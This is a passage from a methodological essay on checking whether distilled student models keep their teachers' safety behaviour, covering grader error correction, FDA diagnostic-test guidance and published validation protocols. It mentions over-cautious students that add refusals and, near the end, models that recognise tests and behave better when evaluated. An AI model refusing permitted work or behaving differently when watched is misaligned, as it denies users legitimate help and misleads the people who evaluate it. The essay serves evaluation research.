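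All of these counts should come from complete replies that each model writes by itself, because a student can apologise in its first sentence and comply in its third. The developer can report token agreement beside them, averaged separately for acceptable and unacceptable replies. If the two averages are about the same, as they were in Ma's mathematics experiment, token agreement cannot replace checking the replies. For replies that go wrong, the developer can also have the teacher continue from several points in the student's text.

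### Checking the cases where both parties agree

Labelling every reply by hand is expensive, but labelling only the disagreements misses errors that the student and teacher share. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) rejects the same shortcut in medical testing, where it is called "discrepant resolution". Someone compares a new test with an existing one, settles the disagreements with a better method, and assumes that the remaining results are correct. The guidance warns that "Two tests could agree and both be wrong." To estimate accuracy, evaluators must also apply the better method to some of the cases where the two tests agree.

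*Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed financial models, compares two AI graders, DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 5, which gave the same verdict on 91.6% of 3,000 replies. One of the researchers labelled all 252 disagreements and 252 of the agreements without seeing the verdicts. With the two groups weighted by their frequency, DeepSeek matched the human label on 91.4% of replies.

Based on the published figures, checking only the replies on which the two graders disagreed would have missed about 60% of DeepSeek's errors. The human sided with DeepSeek in about three fifths of those disagreements, so its errors there amount to about 3.4% of all replies. Its total error rate was 8.6%, so the other 5.2% must be replies on which the graders agreed and the human disagreed with both.

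Two more of the FDA's rules apply to student models. The labelling process must not use the output of the model under test, since that biases the labels in the model's favour. Researchers also shouldn't discard ambiguous results. The guidance suggests, as one option, calculating the figures twice, counting ambiguous results first as positive and then as negative. For a student that often half-refuses, the difference between the two sets of figures would show how much they depend on the definition of a refusal.

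### Correcting for a grader's errors

For larger samples, a developer will want an AI grader to label most of the replies. If people label a smaller sample, the developer can estimate how often the grader misses harmful replies and how often it raises false alarms, and correct the share it flags. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula for medical screening in 1978:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

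Suppose a grader flags 80% of harmful replies (its sensitivity) and passes 98% of harmless ones (its specificity). If it flags 5% of a student's replies, the corrected estimate of the student's harmful-reply rate is (0.05 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1), or 3.8%. The denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is called Youden's J.

The correction is unreliable when harmful replies are rare. Suppose the 98% specificity comes from 100 harmless replies, of which the grader passed 98. Its 95% interval is then about 93% to 99.4%. The corrected rate is 5.5% at the upper end and negative at the lower end, where false alarms alone could explain every flag. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that running the grader on more replies cannot remove the uncertainty in the human-labelled sample.

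*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes both sources of uncertainty. In one of its examples, a grader approves 30% of answers, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. About 200 human labels, split equally between right and wrong answers, make the interval narrower than 10 percentage points. That may be precise enough for a benchmark score, but it is useless for measuring a behaviour that occurs in 1% of replies. The paper also shows that an unequal split can narrow the interval. For the grader in the previous example, its rule would put about six times as many labels on harmless replies as on harmful ones.

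Human labels alone sometimes give a more precise estimate than a corrected grader. Lee and colleagues compare the correction with using only human labels on a random sample of the same size. On votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' replies, none of the seven graders they examined was accurate enough for the correction to be more precise. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. Their formula implies that a grader needs very high specificity when the behaviour is rare. If 1% of replies are harmful and the grader catches 90% of them, its specificity must exceed about 99.3% for the corrected estimate to be more precise than human labels alone.

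The formula doesn't help when the grader flags nothing, because it then gives zero or a negative number whatever the true rate is. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports such a case from a production system in which AI agents handled transactions. The grader had found only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect, and in one batch it flagged nothing.

A developer might also measure the grader's error rates on the teacher's replies and use the same rates for the student. Lee and colleagues show that this works if the grader's error rates stay the same, even when the share of good replies changes. But the error rates can differ a great deal between models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found that Mistral Large, when grading answers to biology questions, had a J of 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

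| Estimate of Gemma's lead over Qwen | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 |
| Grader's uncorrected verdicts | −12.7 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 (interval −63.5 to +52.8) |
| Prediction-powered method, separate labels | +14.9 |

Correcting the estimate with shared error rates made it worse, and the confidence interval, −49 to −19, was far from the true value. Correcting with separate error rates avoided this false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful.

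The method in the last row starts from the human labels and uses the grader only to adjust them:

estimate = human rate on labelled replies + λ · (grader's rate on all replies − grader's rate on labelled replies)

When the grader is poor, the weight λ shrinks towards zero and the human estimate barely changes. Fiedler cites *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) for the finding that this method is also more precise than Rogan and Gladen's formula. The method requires the labelled replies to resemble the rest, so a developer who has sampled harmful prompts more heavily should apply it within each group and then weight the results. In the biology test, the method correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, and the interval narrowly missed the true value, so developers with a grader this weak should make more modest claims.

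Checking the grader means labelling some replies from both the student and the teacher. Distillation can change a model's style as well as its behaviour, so a grader that detects the teacher's harmful replies may miss the student's.

### How published protocols compare

Several groups have published protocols for parts of this problem, though none of those in the table was written for distilled students.

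| Protocol | Written for | Main requirements | What it can miss in a student |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | Medical tests with two outcomes | Full table, agreement on each outcome with intervals, reference check on some agreed cases | Whether agreement comes from copying or from shared accuracy |
| Norman and colleagues | AI graders | Kappa, both answer orders, at least three runs, at least two benchmarks | Direction of the errors, and errors in the reference labels |
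| Fiedler | Scores corrected for grader error | Sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with intervals | Behaviours missing from the sample |
| Kaur | Tests that find no harm | Exact counts, upper bounds, clustering, the test's detection rate | Excessive caution, and whether a fault came from the teacher |

The FDA's guidance on diagnostic tests is the closest match to this problem. The FDA discourages reporting overall agreement alone and warns that Cohen's kappa can also mislead. Where no trustworthy reference exists, it recommends reporting "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement". If the teacher is the comparison and a refusal counts as positive, these equal one minus the missed-refusal rate and one minus the added-refusal rate. The FDA avoids the terms "sensitivity" and "specificity" here because the comparison does not show which test is right.

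Norman and colleagues propose a five-step "Minimum Viable Validation Protocol":

1. Report kappa or Krippendorff's alpha beside the match rate, and treat it as the main figure.
2. Present each pair of answers in both orders and report position bias.
3. Repeat the grading at least three times.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on people's preferences and one on correctness.
5. If repeatability exceeds 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the grader reliable.

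The second and fourth steps catch failures that a match rate misses, and the fourth is well supported by evidence that the graders changed rank between benchmarks. The fifth step's limit of 0.10 on position bias is generous. Under the paper's definition, a grader that always names a winner could score just below that limit even if nearly a fifth of its verdicts depended on the order of the answers.

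Making kappa the main figure is the weakest part, because the over-cautious Student C and the over-compliant Student D have the same kappa. Kappa can also convey little by itself. In a validation reported in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), an AI grader matched the reference on 102 of 105 replies for one criterion, yet kappa was 0.000. For a yes-or-no verdict, this can happen only if either the grader or the reference gave the same answer all 105 times. On another criterion, the grader matched fewer replies, 98 of 105, but kappa was 0.868. Readers can't tell from either figure what happened on the first criterion, but they could from the four counts.

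Unlike the others, Kaur's template includes a positive control. Before trusting a test that finds nothing, the developer runs it on a model known to have the fault and reports how often the test detects it. A developer could check the seven steps in the same way, by training one student to lose a particular refusal and another to copy a particular fault, then seeing whether the published tables reveal both.

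*LLJ Cards* (2026) lists questions for anyone who reports results from an AI grader. They include whether the test set contained hard cases, whether the researchers checked the grader's validity as well as its reliability, and what the criteria miss. The checklist is easy to adopt, but researchers could answer "yes, we validated the grader" on the basis of 99% agreement with people who hardly ever flagged anything, so the answers need to include the underlying counts.

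### Cost and unlisted behaviours

Testing ten behaviours with 300 prompts each would require 3,000 labels. At a minute per label, that is 50 hours of labelling, or 100 with a second labeller, which is modest for a model that many people will use. The control student takes much more work, because it may require a second teacher. It is also the easiest step to leave out, because it shows where the agreement comes from rather than whether the student is safe. A developer who leaves it out should not describe high agreement as evidence of copying.

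Measuring much rarer failures requires other methods, and two from October 2026 reduce the number of replies needed. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) pushes a model back along the direction in which safety training changed it, measures the failure where it is common, and extrapolates to the original model. In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of direct measurement. That is accurate enough to distinguish a failure rate of one in ten thousand from one in a million, but not to show that a student fails twice as often as its teacher. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and devotes more of the sampling to partly written replies that seem likely to end in a failure.

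No list of behaviours will be complete. Zhao and Zhong's student models often picked up traits that were related but not identical to their teacher's. A partial safeguard is to have people read random pairs of complete replies to ordinary prompts and describe any difference that matters, without giving them a list of categories. If readers find no such differences in 300 pairs, and would have noticed them, the differences probably affect fewer than 1% of ordinary prompts. This check would almost certainly miss a failure that affects one prompt in ten thousand.

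### Noisy labels, suspected tests and flawed teachers

Even a low error rate in the independent labels can make false failures outnumber real ones in the most important cell, which counts the harmful requests that both models answer. In the worked example, both models answer 90 harmful requests and 98,090 harmless ones. If labellers wrongly marked 1% of those harmless requests as harmful, about 980 correct answers would be added to the 90 real failures. A second person who doesn't know the first label should therefore check every prompt in that cell. They should also check a random sample from the other cells, because checking that cell alone could only lower the failure count. Disputed prompts that have no single right answer need a third row in the table, since putting them in either of the other two would count a reasonable reply as a failure.

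A harder problem is a model that behaves differently when its input looks like a test. If student and teacher both recognise the test and refuse everything they should, the table will show perfect results but won't describe what users receive. Kaur argues that adding more tests of the same kind can't solve this, because a single decision by the model to behave well affects every result. A positive control doesn't solve it either if the control model can't recognise tests.

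Developers can make tests harder to recognise by taking prompts from real use and keeping the deployed system's instructions and tools. Public test prompts are a poor substitute. Kaur compared two well-known collections of harmful requests with 9,089 real user messages and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the messages. But the messages came mostly from ordinary use, so the collections may be closer to real attacks. Developers can also compare refusal rates in the test with those on similar prompts after release. A gap would be a warning, but matching rates would not prove that the model behaves the same everywhere.

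Finally, a developer may want the student to differ from its teacher. The FDA notes that a new medical test can agree poorly with an old one because it is better or because it is worse, and that no statistic calculated from the two tests alone can show which. The three-way table can, because it counts corrections separately from losses. The smallest generative student in Da Cruz Filho and colleagues' study may be an example. It raised false alarms on 3.8% of harmless prompts, compared with 4.8% for its teacher, a difference of about six prompts out of 600. Whether this is a real improvement depends on how many prompts only one of the two models flagged, which the percentages don't show.
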